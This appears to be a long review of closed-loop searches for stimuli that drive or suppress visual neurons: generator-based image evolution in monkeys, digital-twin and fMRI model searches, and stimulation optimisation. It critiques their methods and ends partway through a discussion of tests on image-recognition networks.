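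Yamane, Carlson and colleagues (2008), in *A neural code for three-dimensional object shape in macaque inferotemporal cortex*, evolved three-dimensional shapes. Earlier work on how the inferotemporal cortex (IT), a late stage of the object-recognition pathway, responds to shape had mostly used flat patterns. Yamane and colleagues found neurons tuned to the three-dimensional orientation and curvature of pieces of surface, and to how those pieces fit together.

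In all of these searches, the experimenter chose which parameters to vary. A search that doesn't vary colour can't reveal that a neuron responds to it. A neuron that prefers faces may also respond to high curvature, and a search over curved shapes would reveal the response to curvature but not the preference for faces.

### A generator as the search space

In *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network* (2019), Ponce, Xiao and colleagues replaced the hand-picked parameters with a generator, a neural network that turns a short vector of numbers into an image.

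The alternative was to search over pixels, but a colour image of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 values, and almost every setting of them looks like static. If a genetic algorithm started from static, no image in the first generation would drive the neuron much better than any other, so the algorithm would have little basis for selection. Experimenters had mapped neurons in early visual areas by averaging their responses to random noise, but this had not given useful results in higher areas.

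The generator converts 4,096 numbers, called the image code, into a picture, and the same code always produces the same picture. Alexey Dosovitskiy and Thomas Brox had trained it on more than a million photographs to reconstruct each photograph from the activity it produced in one layer of AlexNet, an image-recognition network. That layer has 4,096 units, so the code has 4,096 numbers. Because the generator learned from photographs, changing the code tends to alter something coherent, such as a contour or a patch of colour, whereas changing random pixels would only add speckle.

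Ponce and colleagues first showed that the generator could draw rough versions of pictures unlike its training photographs, including a Monet painting. They then tested whether the genetic algorithm could find a target image, since a search can miss an image even when the generator can draw it. They built dummy neurons that responded more strongly the closer an image was to a target picture, and the algorithm found codes that produced similar pictures.

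The search can only find images that the generator can produce. The generator makes only still images, so for a neuron that responds best to motion, the search will end up with the best still image. The generator also introduces artifacts, such as a stereotyped patch right of centre in some images, which Ponce and colleagues traced to a common fault in training. The patch appeared in simulated runs as well as in the monkey experiments. A feature of an evolved image is therefore good evidence about a neuron only if it recurs in that neuron's runs and is missing from the runs of other neurons.

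### How a run works

A monkey looks at a small spot while images appear for 100 ms each, with a blank screen in between. The score is the neuron's firing rate from 70 to 200 ms after the image appears, minus r₀, its rate in the first 60 ms of the same presentation, when the image has had little time to affect it.

The first generation has 40 grey textures. In each later generation, the ten highest-scoring codes pass through unchanged and the algorithm makes 30 new ones. Each new code has two parents and takes about three quarters of its numbers from one and the rest from the other. Each number then has a 25 percent chance of mutating by an amount drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation 0.75.

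The algorithm picks parents at random, with odds that depend on their scores. If z is the number of standard deviations by which an image's score exceeds its generation's average, its chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

exp(0.5 z)

An image one standard deviation above average is therefore only about 1.6 times as likely to breed as an average one. This weak selection makes sense because each score comes from a single presentation. The ten survivors also get new scores in the next generation, so an image that scored high by luck will probably not survive long.

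A run lasted up to 250 generations, or 10,000 presentations of generated images, and took one to three hours. Every generation also included 40 presentations of reference images, such as photographs of faces, bodies and places, which served the same purpose as Vila and colleagues' yardstick. Ponce and colleagues treated the brain as a black box. They used gradients only to compute the codes for the starting textures, and those gradients passed through the generator, which they could inspect.

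### What the neurons' images looked like

Ponce and colleagues ran 46 searches in the inferotemporal cortex (IT) of six monkeys, some guided by a single neuron and others by a multi-unit, the combined spikes of several neurons near one electrode. Responses to the generated images changed significantly in 45 of the 46 searches, and the average increase per monkey ranged from 25 to 84 spikes per second. The average change for reference images ranged from −11 to +9 spikes per second, so drift can't explain the increase.

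One neuron in the posterior part of IT, labelled Ri-10, evolved a brown object topped by a smaller pink or brown region with dark spots. Three runs on different days ended with similar pictures, though not identical ones. Over the run that the paper describes in most detail, the neuron's response to generated images rose by about 52 spikes per second while its response to reference images fell by about 16. (The paper gives these as changes "per generation", but its fitting method shows that they are totals for the run.)

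Two days later, Ponce and colleagues showed the same neuron 2,550 natural images and the best generated image from each of 210 generations, averaging 10 to 12 presentations of each. Images from late generations drew larger responses than those from early ones. These responses came from new trials, so they are free of the search's selection bias. Among the natural images, the neuron responded best to monkeys, and five of its top ten showed a monkey's head and torso. The evolved image, which has a spotted pink shape on a brown one, looks like a crude version of a monkey's head and torso.

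The comparison with natural images across all 46 runs is weaker. Ponce and colleagues compared the highest response to any generated image with the highest response to any reference image. The generated image's response was significantly higher in 24 runs and the reference image's in one, with no significant difference in the other 21. Noise inflates both maxima, but it probably inflates the generated one more. Late generations consist mostly of effective images, any of which could produce a very high response through noise, while only a few of the reference images suit any one neuron.

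Ponce and colleagues ran a smaller but fairer comparison at two sites in one monkey. They showed both evolved images and images that a fitted model of the same site predicted would be highly effective. Each image got 25 to 36 trials, and the evolved images were significantly more effective.

At one of the few sites where photographs drew stronger responses than the evolved images, the difference averaged four spikes per second. The most effective photographs showed a member of the animal-care staff who visited the monkeys every day in a mask and gown. The site's evolved images, which the search had developed from grey textures, somewhat resembled this person. This is a good argument for not choosing the parameters by hand, since a researcher would be unlikely to include a masked caretaker in a list of basic visual features.

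After trying the algorithm on artificial units, Ponce and colleagues tested it on the primary visual cortex, V1, where the right answer is largely known because neurons there respond to edges of a particular orientation. In six runs on four sites, the orientations in the evolved images had an average correlation of 0.59 with the preferences measured separately using striped patterns, compared with 0.01 for shuffled data.

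In another set of runs, the score was the average response of all the sites on an electrode array, up to 32. Firing rose significantly at 61, 93 and 99.5 percent of the individual sites in three monkeys. The average can therefore rise without a significant increase at many of the sites, as it did in the first monkey.

### The same neuron searched with two generators

If the generator determines which images a search can reach, searches with two different generators might produce different results for the same neuron. In *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, Wang and Ponce (2026) tested this in V1, the intermediate area V4, and posterior IT (PIT).

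One generator, which Wang and Ponce call DeePSim, was the one from 2019. Most of its pictures look like textures or fragments and contain no whole objects. The other, BigGAN, draws realistic photographs of objects from a code of 256 numbers. Half of the code sets the kind of object, and the other half sets details such as pose and size. BigGAN's pictures are statistically much closer to real photographs. But when Wang and Ponce used each generator to reproduce random photographs, DeePSim's copies were far more faithful, because BigGAN tended to draw an object regardless of what the photograph showed.

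In each session, Wang and Ponce chose a driver unit and ran two searches for it at once, one per generator. They mixed the images from both searches in random order so that changes in the monkey's alertness or the recording affected both alike. Each image appeared once per generation, and its score was the driver unit's average firing rate from 50 to 200 ms. Both searches used CMA-ES, with a step size suited to each generator. Wang and Ponce collected 170 paired runs in two monkeys and kept 154 after dropping short or unstable sessions. The 154 runs do not represent 154 independent neurons, because they came from 87 electrode locations, some of which were used several times.

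| Area | Successful texture searches | Successful object searches | Higher response at the end | Generations to converge, texture search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | Texture | 10 |
| V4 | 37 of 38 | 20 of 38 | Texture | 14 |
| PIT | 67 of 106 | 65 of 106 | No clear difference | 22 |

A search counted as successful if firing was significantly higher in two consecutive generations than in the first two (p < 0.01). Wang and Ponce seem to have tested the best pair of generations in each run, which makes the criterion a little too easy to meet. This can't explain the contrast between the two searches in V1, because it would have helped both.

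The V1 result shows how much the search space matters. Evolution found better images for these neurons in all ten runs with DeePSim and in none with BigGAN, so an experimenter with only BigGAN would have concluded that evolution couldn't find any. The difference is very large, although ten runs in two animals is a small sample.

Success is a poor measure of strength because it compares each search with its own start. BigGAN's first images drew higher responses than DeePSim's in all three areas, so its searches had less room to improve. The final responses are more informative. Wang and Ponce divided each response by the highest generation average that the driver unit reached in either search. In the V4 runs where both searches succeeded, DeePSim ended at 0.90 and BigGAN at 0.78, so the maximum influence of an image on the same neuron looks about 13 percent smaller with BigGAN. The true gap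 is probably larger, because this comparison leaves out the runs where BigGAN failed. In PIT, both searches ended at 0.82.

In PIT, images from the two generators drove neurons equally strongly but could look different. At one site, the BigGAN search produced a dark, rounded object with an orange-red centre, while the DeePSim search produced a jumble of colours with a similar orange-red feature in the same place. Wang and Ponce argue that the neurons respond to local features like this one, which both generators can produce, rather than to whole objects. The evidence across all the runs modestly supports this. They mapped which parts of the images best predicted firing, and the maps from the two searches had a median correlation of 0.13 for the same driver unit, compared with 0.004 for different ones.

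Success in PIT was also less common than in the 2019 paper, even with the same generator. The two papers define success differently, which may explain part of the difference. The runs were also much shorter, at 10 to 60 generations, and most recordings were multi-unit. When one search failed in PIT, the other often failed too, which suggests that some sites gave poor signals.

### Timing, and whether the searches reached a peak

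Searches in PIT converged faster with BigGAN, the object generator. When both searches succeeded, the object search took 17.7 generations to make 80 percent of its gain and the texture search took 22.3. Wang and Ponce interpret the faster convergence as a sign that the object generator suits the neurons' preferences. BigGAN may also be easier to search because its code has 256 numbers, compared with 4,096 for the texture generator. They reply that an easier generator should do better in every area, whereas the advantage shifted gradually from texture to object between V1 and PIT. This is a fair reply, but the generators also differ in architecture and training, and the experiment cannot separate the effects of these differences from the effect of generating objects rather than textures.

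In PIT, texture images drew the stronger response from 50 to 90 ms after the image appeared, and object images drew the stronger response from 110 ms onward. These differences cancel over the full scoring window, which is why the end points looked equal. Wang and Ponce would probably have found a clear advantage for texture images if they had scored only the early spikes, and for object images if they had scored only the late ones.

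Other recordings also suggest that a neuron's preferences can change during a single response. Shi, Bi and colleagues (2026) found in *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex* that face-selective cells in IT first respond in a way suited to detecting a face, then in a way suited to telling individual faces apart. Averaging the firing rate over the whole response would blend the two.

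Wang and Ponce also checked whether the BigGAN searches had reached a peak. In 55 further experiments, with two more monkeys, they started from the final code and moved away from it in 10 to 20 different directions, measuring the response at each step. After searches that had raised firing strongly, 52 percent of the directions that affected the neuron gave a curve with a peak in the middle, and the peaks clustered near the final code. Another 12 percent gave a steady ramp, which means that the search stopped while there were still better images to find. After weak searches, 25 percent gave a peak and 36 percent gave a ramp.

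Like the narrower check that Vila and colleagues made with their five laser parameters, this check can't rule out a higher peak elsewhere in BigGAN's space or outside it. Ponce and colleagues questioned whether a neuron has a single best image, since many visual neurons respond equally well to the same feature in several positions.

### Extreme images and ordinary vision

A monkey will never see most of the evolved images outside the laboratory, so we may not learn much from them about how its neurons respond to ordinary scenes. Ponce and colleagues suggested that some of the images go beyond anything the animal would normally encounter.

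The researchers tested whether the images were informative anyway. In three monkeys, they ran three or four searches on the same site and took the best image from the last generation of each. They then used AlexNet to compare it with tens of thousands of other pictures, and chose the ten most similar, ten from the middle of the ranking and the ten least similar. In the same session, they showed the monkey all 30 while recording from the same site.

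The neurons responded most to the evolved images, next most to the pictures most similar to them, and least to the middle and least similar groups. A straight line fitted across the three groups of pictures fell by a median of 6 to 21 spikes per second from one group to the next, depending on the monkey. Similarity to the evolved image therefore partly predicts responses to pictures that were not used in the search.

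Similarity to the evolved image predicts a neuron's responses only coarsely. It separates the ten closest pictures from the rest, and for a neuron that prefers monkeys, the closest pictures tend to show monkeys and dogs, while the furthest show places and straight-edged textures. An experimenter could have made much the same prediction after showing the neuron a few hundred photographs. A harder test would be to check whether similarity to the evolved image predicts responses better than similarity to the photograph that drew the strongest response.

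Evolved images may also be a poor guide to how well a neuron tolerates changes to an image. When Ponce and colleagues moved, resized and rotated their pictures, the ranking of a neuron's responses changed less for natural images than for evolved ones. The measured tolerance depends on how strongly the chosen images drive the neuron.

Work on hearing suggests that a neuron may have evolved to handle stimuli that are rare in nature. In *Testing the Efficiency of Sensory Coding with Optimal Stimulus Ensembles*, Machens, Gollisch and colleagues (2005) used an automatic search to find the sets of sounds that grasshopper auditory receptors are best suited to encode. These sets differed from the sounds of the natural environment as a whole but largely overlapped with sounds that matter to the animal's behaviour.

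A harder objection, raised in *Sparse Representation of Sounds in the Unanesthetized Auditory Cortex*, is that finding a stimulus that drives one neuron well reveals little about how neurons as a group represent it, since most sounds drive most neurons only weakly. The near-and-far test does not answer this, because it measured only the site that had steered the search. The runs also do not show the lower end of a neuron's range, because all of them bred for higher firing. *Temporal recurrence as a general mechanism to explain neural responses* notes the same limitation in its own search for effective sounds: maximising a response can overlook suppression.

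## Searches scored by a model of the brain

The searches in monkeys bred images only to raise a neuron's firing. Finding images that lower it takes a second search about as long as the first, and the experimenter may lose the neuron's signal before finishing both. Searching on a model of the neuron avoids this problem. The experimenter records responses to several thousand patterns, fits a model that predicts the response to any pattern, searches on the model for as long as necessary, and then presents the patterns the search finds to the real animal or person.

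### More evaluations, and a new kind of error

Each evaluation takes very little time on a fitted model. Karantzas, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, searched for images of 93 by 93 pixels, or 8,649 numbers, on models of neurons in monkey V1. An experimenter who tried to climb the slope of a living neuron's response by changing one pixel at a time would need 8,649 presentations for each step. The 256 steps that Karantzas and colleagues used would need 2.2 million presentations, or about 74 hours at their rate of 120 ms per image, even if the neuron responded without noise. With the model, one calculation gives the slope for every pixel.

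The model also gives the same prediction every time, so the algorithm never breeds from a pattern that merely had a lucky trial. But the predictions contain errors of their own. If p(x) is the influence that the model predicts for pattern x, then

p(x) = e(x) + m(x)

where e(x) is the true influence and m(x) is the model's error. A search for the highest p(x) favours patterns with a large true effect, but it also favours patterns for which the model errs upward. A search for the lowest p(x) favours errors in the other direction.

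This is selection bias again, but repetition can't remove it, because the model makes the same error each time it runs on a pattern, whereas a neuron's noise varies from trial to trial. The bias can also be larger, because the search covers many more patterns. Karantzas and colleagues screened 1.28 million photographs. If none of them had any effect and the model's errors were independent and normally distributed, the highest prediction would be about 4.9 standard deviations above the true value of zero, compared with 2.2 for the best of 48 laser patterns. Similar photographs probably produce similar errors, so the real figure should be lower.

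Gradient search can also produce an image that no longer resembles a photograph or anything else in the model's training data, because it changes the pixels in whatever way improves the predicted score. Models tend to be less accurate on such images. Gifford, Jastrzębowska and colleagues (2025), in *In silico discovery of representational relationships across visual cortex*, fitted models to human brain scans and tested them on new natural scenes and on artificial images. After correction for noise in the scans, the models explained 78 percent of the variance in V1 for natural scenes and 61 percent for artificial images. For V4, the figures were 53 and 39 percent.

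The test in the real system is therefore essential, though some papers omit it. *NeuroVolve* (Chen, Jamison and colleagues, 2025) used gradients on a model of human brain scans to design images that drive one area, suppress it, or make the responses of two areas diverge. The predicted responses to the finished images exceeded the responses to natural images. Both a successful search and one that exploited the model's errors would produce this result.

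A model's assumptions can also rule out an answer in advance. *Bayesian target optimisation for high-precision holographic optogenetics*, by Triplett, Gajowa and colleagues, describes a method for aiming laser spots so that chosen neurons fire and their neighbours do not. In the fitted model, light can raise a neuron's chance of firing or leave it unchanged, but never lower it. This is sensible for light that falls directly on a cell with an excitatory channel, and in simulations the optimised spots cut the error by about 75 percent. But light on one cell can suppress another through the circuit, and no search on this model could find that effect.

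### Both ends of one neuron's range

Karantzas and colleagues did search for both signs, and in the same neurons, which the laser experiment had not done.

The monkeys held their gaze on a spot while images appeared 15 in a row, for 120 ms each. A session included 7,500 to 15,000 different images, most of them shown only once, plus a small test set that the experimenters repeated 20 to 50 times. From these data, Karantzas and colleagues built a digital twin of each neuron, a neural network that predicts the neuron's response to any image. The twin has two parts:

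- a core, which many neurons share, turns the image into a large set of visual features. Karantzas and colleagues took it from a network that others had already trained to recognise objects;
- a readout, which belongs to one neuron, learns which part of the image the neuron responds to and how much weight each feature has.

They kept a neuron only if its average responses to the test images correlated above 0.4 with the twin's predictions. They used the same criterion in mice, recording from V1 and two neighbouring visual areas, LM and LI.

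| Animal and area | Neurons recorded | Neurons kept | Method of finding extreme images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monkey V1 | 453 | 443 | Gradient search and screening |
| Monkey V4 | 394 | 205 | Gradient search and screening |
| Mouse V1 | 598 | 561 | Screening |
| Mouse LM | 350 | 325 | Screening |
| Mouse LI | 126 | 113 | Screening |

The gradient search started from random noise. At each of its 256 steps, it calculated how the predicted response would change with every element of the image, then adjusted the image to raise the prediction. It averaged this calculation over four slightly shifted copies of the image so that the result would not depend on the exact position of a few pixels. The search produced the neuron's most exciting image, and reversing its direction produced the least exciting one. For V1, the search adjusted the pixels themselves. For V4, it kept the balance of coarse and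 fine detail found in photographs and adjusted only how that detail lined up, which kept the images closer to natural ones.

All of these images had to have the same overall contrast, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values. Otherwise, the search for the least exciting image could fade the picture to plain grey, much as the lowering laser runs could turn the power down to zero. With contrast fixed, a low prediction has to come from what the image contains. But two images with the same total contrast can still differ in how much of it suits the neuron, and Karantzas and colleagues say they can't entirely exclude remaining effects of contrast on suppression.

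Screening is simpler. The twin predicts the response to every picture in a large collection, and the experimenter looks at the pictures with the highest and lowest predicted responses. Screening needs no gradients and can't generate strange images, but it can only find pictures that are already in the collection.

In monkey V1, the most exciting images showed edges and stripes of a particular orientation, as decades of earlier work would predict. The least exciting images were just as orderly. Some showed stripes at right angles to the preferred ones, a known cause of suppression, and others differed from the preferred images in stripe width, position or texture. Karantzas and colleagues also simulated the two textbook kinds of V1 neuron, but neither matched the real results. The simulated simple cells responded least to their preferred stripes with light and dark swapped, and the simulated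 complex cells responded about equally weakly to many unrelated pictures.

In V4, the images that excited neurons most had curved outlines, textures, colour combinations and sometimes eye-like shapes. The images that excited them least had other outlines, textures and colours, which were not simply the opposites of the first set and had no obvious relation to it. An experimenter therefore could not work out a neuron's suppressive image from its preferred one and would need a separate search to find it.

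The most and least exciting images in the mouse also formed distinct, coherent groups. Karantzas and colleagues did not synthesise images for the mouse, so the claim that the same principle holds in both species depends on the screening.

The twins also predicted how one neuron's extreme images would affect other neurons. An image that strongly excited one neuron tended to have a strong effect on many others in the same area, and an image that suppressed it tended either to excite or to suppress others. Images chosen for one monkey's neurons had similar effects on the twins of another monkey's neurons. The contrast among neurons is stronger than among the passenger units in the laser experiment, because the same image seems to excite some neurons and suppress others.

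### Why some neurons show only one sign

The control response r₀ in these experiments is the neuron's firing rate while the monkey looks at a grey screen. The firing rate can't fall below zero, so e(x) can't fall below −r₀. A neuron that is almost silent at rest can therefore show almost no suppression. If it fires at two spikes per second, complete suppression would remove an average of only 0.24 spikes from the 120 ms that the V1 score covers.

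Karantzas and colleagues dealt with this by dividing the neurons according to skewness, a measure of how lopsided their responses were. Some neurons respond strongly to a few images and hardly at all to the rest, which gives a distribution with a long upper tail. Others vary more evenly around a higher resting rate. The researchers set the threshold at 2, the skewness of an exponential distribution. The suppression results come from the neurons below this threshold, 315 in V1 and 168 in V4. The neurons' skewness values have no natural gap at 2, and the researchers describe the threshold as a convenience.

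These 168 neurons are 82 percent of the V4 neurons with good twins but only 43 percent of all those recorded. Low skewness also doesn't establish suppression, because a neuron's responses could be spread evenly over a range entirely above its resting rate. The paper is therefore better evidence that many neurons are excited by some inputs and suppressed by others than it is for any particular percentage.

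For the neurons above the line, a search for the least exciting image returns little of use. Some images could still inhibit these neurons by holding a silent neuron further below its firing threshold without changing its spike count. An experimenter could reveal this inhibition by adding a second stimulus that makes the neuron fire, much as the burst of noise in the laser experiment gave the cortex some activity to suppress.

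### How well the recordings confirm the suppression

Karantzas and colleagues checked the twins against recorded responses to test images kept out of the training data. For each neuron, they took the test images with the highest and lowest predicted responses and checked where the recorded responses to those two images ranked. In neurons with low skewness, the image with the highest prediction ranked high, and the one with the lowest ranked low, with firing below the resting rate. In highly skewed neurons, the image with the highest prediction also ranked high, but the ranks of the images with the lowest predictions were spread almost evenly.

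This is evidence because the responses were not used to train the twins or choose the images. The first of its two problems is that the researchers had kept only neurons whose twins already predicted the test responses fairly well. If predicted and recorded responses are both normally distributed, then for a neuron that barely passes the 0.4 threshold, the image with the lowest of 75 predictions would typically fall at about the 17th percentile of the recorded responses, so the selection itself produced some of the success. This hardly matters in V1, where 98 percent of neurons passed, but almost half failed in V4. The highly skewed neurons passed the same threshold and still did badly on the low end, so passing it did not guarantee success.

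The control is also a problem because the grey screen came at the start of each trial, while the images followed one another without a break. If neurons tire during a run of 15 images, their firing may drop below the earlier grey-screen rate regardless of which image is on the screen. This would not explain why certain images consistently produce the least firing, but it could make a weakly exciting image look suppressive. A grey frame at a random place in the sequence would be a better control. The mouse experiment came closer to this, with a blank screen of 100 to 200 ms after every image.

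The test images were also ordinary pictures, 75 for V1 and the same 75 in both grey and colour for V4, so this check covers only a mild version of the extremes. For the synthesised images, Karantzas and colleagues relied on a second set of models that had played no part in the search. They compared these models' predicted responses to the synthesised images with those to 200,000 natural-looking images of the same size and contrast. The most exciting images ranked near the top and the least exciting near the bottom.

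Checking the results with a second model helps catch errors specific to the first. This check is more demanding for V4, where the second model had a different design, than for V1, where the researchers retrained the same design from a different starting point. In both areas, though, they trained both models on the same recordings. If those recordings cover too few images of some kind, both models may make the same mistake about them.

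Other groups have shown most exciting images to living animals and confirmed that they drive neurons strongly. Least exciting images have been tested much less. Karantzas and colleagues support their general claim by citing V4 recordings in which Gondur and colleagues (2025) also found both preferred and suppressive natural images, but they do not report showing their own synthesised images to an animal. eLife's editors, assessing an earlier version of the paper by Karantzas and colleagues, called the evidence compelling and praised the work as a way to generate hypotheses. The second description fits the synthesised images better, because each is a specific prediction that an experimenter could test in one session by showing the most exciting image, the least exciting image and a grey frame in random order.

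Even a successful test would not show that an inhibitory cell caused the drop, because an image can also lower firing by reducing the excitation that sustains the resting rate. Karantzas and colleagues do not settle which circuit is responsible.

They also claim that a neuron's response varies smoothly between its two extremes. For each V4 neuron, they took the most and least exciting of some 200,000 computer-rendered scenes and scored every scene by its similarity to each of the two, using a separate network trained on human judgments of similarity. These two scores explained 23 percent of the variance in predicted responses for the neurons with low skewness and 13 percent for the others. When random images replaced the two extremes, the figures fell to 4 and 2 percent. The extremes therefore help predict the responses in between, but only roughly, because more than three quarters of the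 variance remains unexplained, and that variance is in the twin's predictions rather than in recorded spikes.

### Evolving images for two areas at once

Gifford and colleagues used a genetic algorithm on models of the brain to study how far one image can move the responses of two brain areas in different directions. Their data came from an earlier project that used functional MRI to scan eight people as they each viewed up to 10,000 natural scenes. Functional MRI tracks changes in blood oxygen and averages over very many neurons. They fitted a separate model for each person and area, starting each from different random settings so that similarities between the models would not make two areas appear related. An area's response was the average over its voxels, the small cubes into which a scanner divides the brain.

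Gifford and colleagues set four goals for V1 and V4: raise both, lower both, raise V1 while lowering V4, and the reverse. They first ranked all 73,000 scenes from the earlier project by the sum of the two predicted responses or by the difference between them, and took 25 scenes for each goal. Natural scenes contain many features, so it was hard to tell which ones produced the predicted responses. They therefore evolved new images that met each goal and were as simple as possible.

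1. The algorithm starts with 1,000 random codes, which the generator from Ponce and colleagues' experiments turns into images.
2. The models predict the V1 and V4 responses to every image, and the algorithm averages the predictions over the eight people.
3. An image passes if both areas lie at least 0.6 beyond their baselines in the intended directions. The unit is the standard deviation of a voxel's responses within a scanning session.
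4. Among the images that pass, a smaller compressed file gets a better score. An image that fails ranks below all of these, by how close it comes to the goal.
5. The 250 best codes survive, and the algorithm breeds 750 new ones from pairs of parents. It does this for 500 generations.

For the goal of raising V1 and lowering V4, with lower scores being better, the score amounts to

S(x) = file size of x, if both areas pass

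S(x) = 10¹⁰ − (V1 response − V4 response), otherwise

The penalty of 10¹⁰ is far larger than any file size, so the search must reach the required responses before it simplifies the picture. File size doesn't have a convenient gradient, so a genetic algorithm is a reasonable choice even though the models are neural networks. The search is black-box, but it evolves images for the models and only indirectly for the brain.

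One run evaluates about 375,000 different images. Showing that many in a scanner, at the four seconds per image that Gifford and colleagues later used, would take more than 17 days without a break. They made ten runs for each of the four goals.

| Goal | Natural scenes selected | Evolved images | Natural scenes in new participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise V1, lower V4 | Fine texture, such as green vegetation | A uniform pattern of fine detail | Both areas moved as intended |
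| Raise V4, lower V1 | Objects on plain backgrounds, such as a plane in the sky | Small object-like shapes on a uniform background | V1 fell, but V4 did not reliably rise |
| Raise both | Cluttered scenes, such as warm-coloured food | Many small shapes packed together | Both areas moved as intended |
| Lower both | Empty skies | Uniform white | Both areas moved as intended |

The ten runs for each goal ended with very similar images. Gifford and colleagues take this as a sign that the images contain the best features for controlling the two areas. The similarity shows that the search was reliable, but all ten runs used the same models, generator and reward for small files, so any error in these would affect every run. The reward for small files favours plain backgrounds and repetition. When the researchers removed it, the images became more complex but kept the same main features, which is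 good evidence that file size alone did not produce them.

In a test on new data, six other people viewed the natural scenes six times each in a scanner. Seven of the eight intended changes (two areas, four goals) appeared in at least four of the six people. The exception was the increase in V4 in the condition meant to raise V4 and lower V1. This failure matters because the images were supposed to separate the two areas in both directions, and they did so fully in only one.

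There are several possible reasons. The V4 models were less accurate than the V1 models, so selection could more easily favour images that the models had scored wrongly. Gifford and colleagues also adjusted the brightness of every picture before the scan, so the participants did not see exactly the images the models had scored. And if the features that V4 responds to usually excite V1 as well, a natural scene that lowers V1's response may contain few features that raise V4's. The new participants did not see the evolved images, so the responses to those images remain predictions.

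Whether an image counts as lowering a response depends on the baseline. Gifford and colleagues compared each response with the average response to a set of typical scenes, whereas Karantzas and colleagues used a grey screen. An image could therefore count as lowering V1's response in the human study while still exciting V1 more than no image would. The uniform white picture that lowers both areas' responses may have very little effect on either area. The fixed-contrast rule in the monkey study would have excluded this picture.

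The results also do not give the sign of V1's influence on V4, because the search changes the image, which can affect both areas at once. Responses in two areas can rise together because one area excites the other, because both respond to the same feature, or because the image contains a separate feature for each. The last explanation seems to fit V1 and V4. Gifford and colleagues expected images that raised responses in both areas to show what the two have in common, but the images instead combined fine detail that suits V1 with object-like shapes that suit V4. To measure V1's influence on V4, an experimenter would have to drive or silence V1 itself while holding the image constant.

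### Electrical stimulation and the state of the brain

Stimulation through implanted electrodes alters the source directly. Experimenters who use it have an especially strong reason to search on a model first, because they can't try thousands of pulse patterns on a patient. Brocker and colleagues (2017) used a genetic algorithm and a simulated circuit to design an irregular pulse pattern for deep brain stimulation, a treatment that sends electrical pulses into structures far below the cortex. They then tested the pattern in rats and in patients.

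A simulation of this kind, like the digital twins above, usually assigns one response to each pattern. A living brain may respond differently to the same pulses from one moment to the next. To allow for this, the definition of influence needs a second variable, s, for the state of the brain just before stimulation:

e(x, s) = r(x, s) − r₀(s)

The control response also depends on s, because how activity would have changed without the pulse depends on where it started.

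Minai, Soldado-Magraner and colleagues (2025), in *OMiSO*, built a system that reads the brain's state and then chooses the stimulation. They tested it in one monkey with a grid of 96 electrodes in the prefrontal cortex, stimulating while the monkey was remembering where a target had appeared. Each pattern used five of 20 candidate electrodes, which makes 15,504 possible patterns. They fixed the strength, rate and length of the stimulation at levels that would not strongly inhibit activity across the whole grid, which excluded the most suppressive settings from the search.

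They summarised the activity on the grid as a point on a two-dimensional map and chose a target point. Each trial ran as follows.

1. The system counts spikes in five bins of 50 ms and works out where activity lies on the map.
2. In the next 50 ms, a fitted model gives each candidate electrode a suitability between 0 and 1 for moving activity from there to the target.
3. The system usually stimulates through the five highest-rated electrodes for 40 ms. Sometimes it picks five partly at random, to explore.
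4. After a gap of 10 ms, it counts spikes for another 50 ms and measures how far activity ended from the target.
5. After a batch of trials, it raises the ratings of electrodes that brought activity close to the target and lowers the others.

The system learns its first ratings from a model fitted to earlier sessions and then corrects them with real responses. The main danger of a model-based search is finding a pattern that works only in the model, but here the rating of such a pattern soon falls. The updates use only the rating model's gradients and need none from the brain.

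Minai and colleagues tested whether state mattered by comparing trials in which the monkey was remembering one of two opposite locations. Activity began in different parts of the map, and it also ended in different parts after the same five-electrode pattern. Models given both the pattern and the earlier activity predicted the end point better than a model given only the pattern. The best of them also outperformed a model given only the earlier activity.

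The outcome of a pattern therefore depends on the state before it, but its influence may not. Suppose a neuron would fire at 5 spikes per second in one state and 15 in another without stimulation. If stimulation changes these rates to 12 and 22, the outcomes differ but the influence is +7 in both states. If it changes them to 12 and 10, the influence is +7 in one state and −5 in the other. Knowing the earlier state would improve a model's predictions in both cases, so an experimenter has to compare trials with and without stimulation within each state to tell them apart. Minai and colleagues recorded trials without stimulation, and these show that every tested pattern moved activity away from where it would otherwise have been. However, the comparison of prediction models does not show that the size or direction of that movement changed with the state.

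The benefit of using state to choose a pattern is also uncertain. Over 14 sessions, a fixed model that used state, in the form of earlier activity, came slightly closer to the target than a fixed model that ignored it, but the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.3). The full system, which also updated its ratings, did better than the fixed model that used state (p = 0.05) and better than an older system that updated itself but ignored state (p = 0.01). The last comparison favours using state, but the two systems also differ in other ways.

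Minai and colleagues expect state information to help less when stimulation is strong, because a strong pulse may drive activity to the same level regardless of where it started. The outcome would then be easy to predict, but the pulse's influence would depend entirely on the starting state. If a pulse always leaves a neuron firing at 10 spikes per second, it excites the neuron when the rate would have been 5 and suppresses it when the rate would have been 15. An experimenter who averaged equally over the two states would measure an influence of zero.

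## The same search on image-recognition networks

A trained image-recognition network always produces the same activation in each unit, or artificial neuron, when shown the same picture, so it has none of the changing state that complicates electrical stimulation. Experimenters can therefore test a search on a network before using recording time on an animal. They can show the network a million pictures, add as much noise as they like, and look up the noise-free response afterwards.

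Researchers also know the network's wiring, so they can build a unit and know in advance which image will excite it most. In *XDream*, Xiao and Kreiman (2020) made artificial units with an excitatory centre and a suppressive ring around it, as many visual neurons have. The images they evolved for these units were confined to the centre and matched the size of the excitatory region.

Because the network's wiring is known, an experimenter can also compute exact gradients and use them to search for the peak. If the gradient search finds a much stronger image than evolution did, evolution stopped too early. Agreement between the two searches is weaker evidence that evolution reached the highest peak, because a gradient search can also get stuck on a minor one.

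In the two main benchmarks, Xiao and Kreiman compared evolved images with the best of a large collection of photographs, and Wang and Ponce compared them with the best image that any of their methods found. Neither comparison shows how far below the true maximum a search ended.

### Evolved images against 1.4 million photographs

XDream combines the generator and genetic algorithm that Ponce and colleagues used on monkeys. Xiao and Kreiman ran it on seven networks: CaffeNet (a slight variant of AlexNet), five deeper networks from the ResNet and Inception families, and PlacesCNN, which has CaffeNet's design but was trained on pictures of scenes. They randomly chose 100 units from each of four layers per network, from early processing to the output. Each run evaluated 10,000 images, in 500 generations of 20.

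One of CaffeNet's output units recognises goldfish. Its highest activation among 10,000 random photographs was 30.67, and among all 1,431,167 photographs in the ImageNet collection it was 40.55. The evolved image reached 72.42. These responses have no noise, so selection bias did not inflate any of them.

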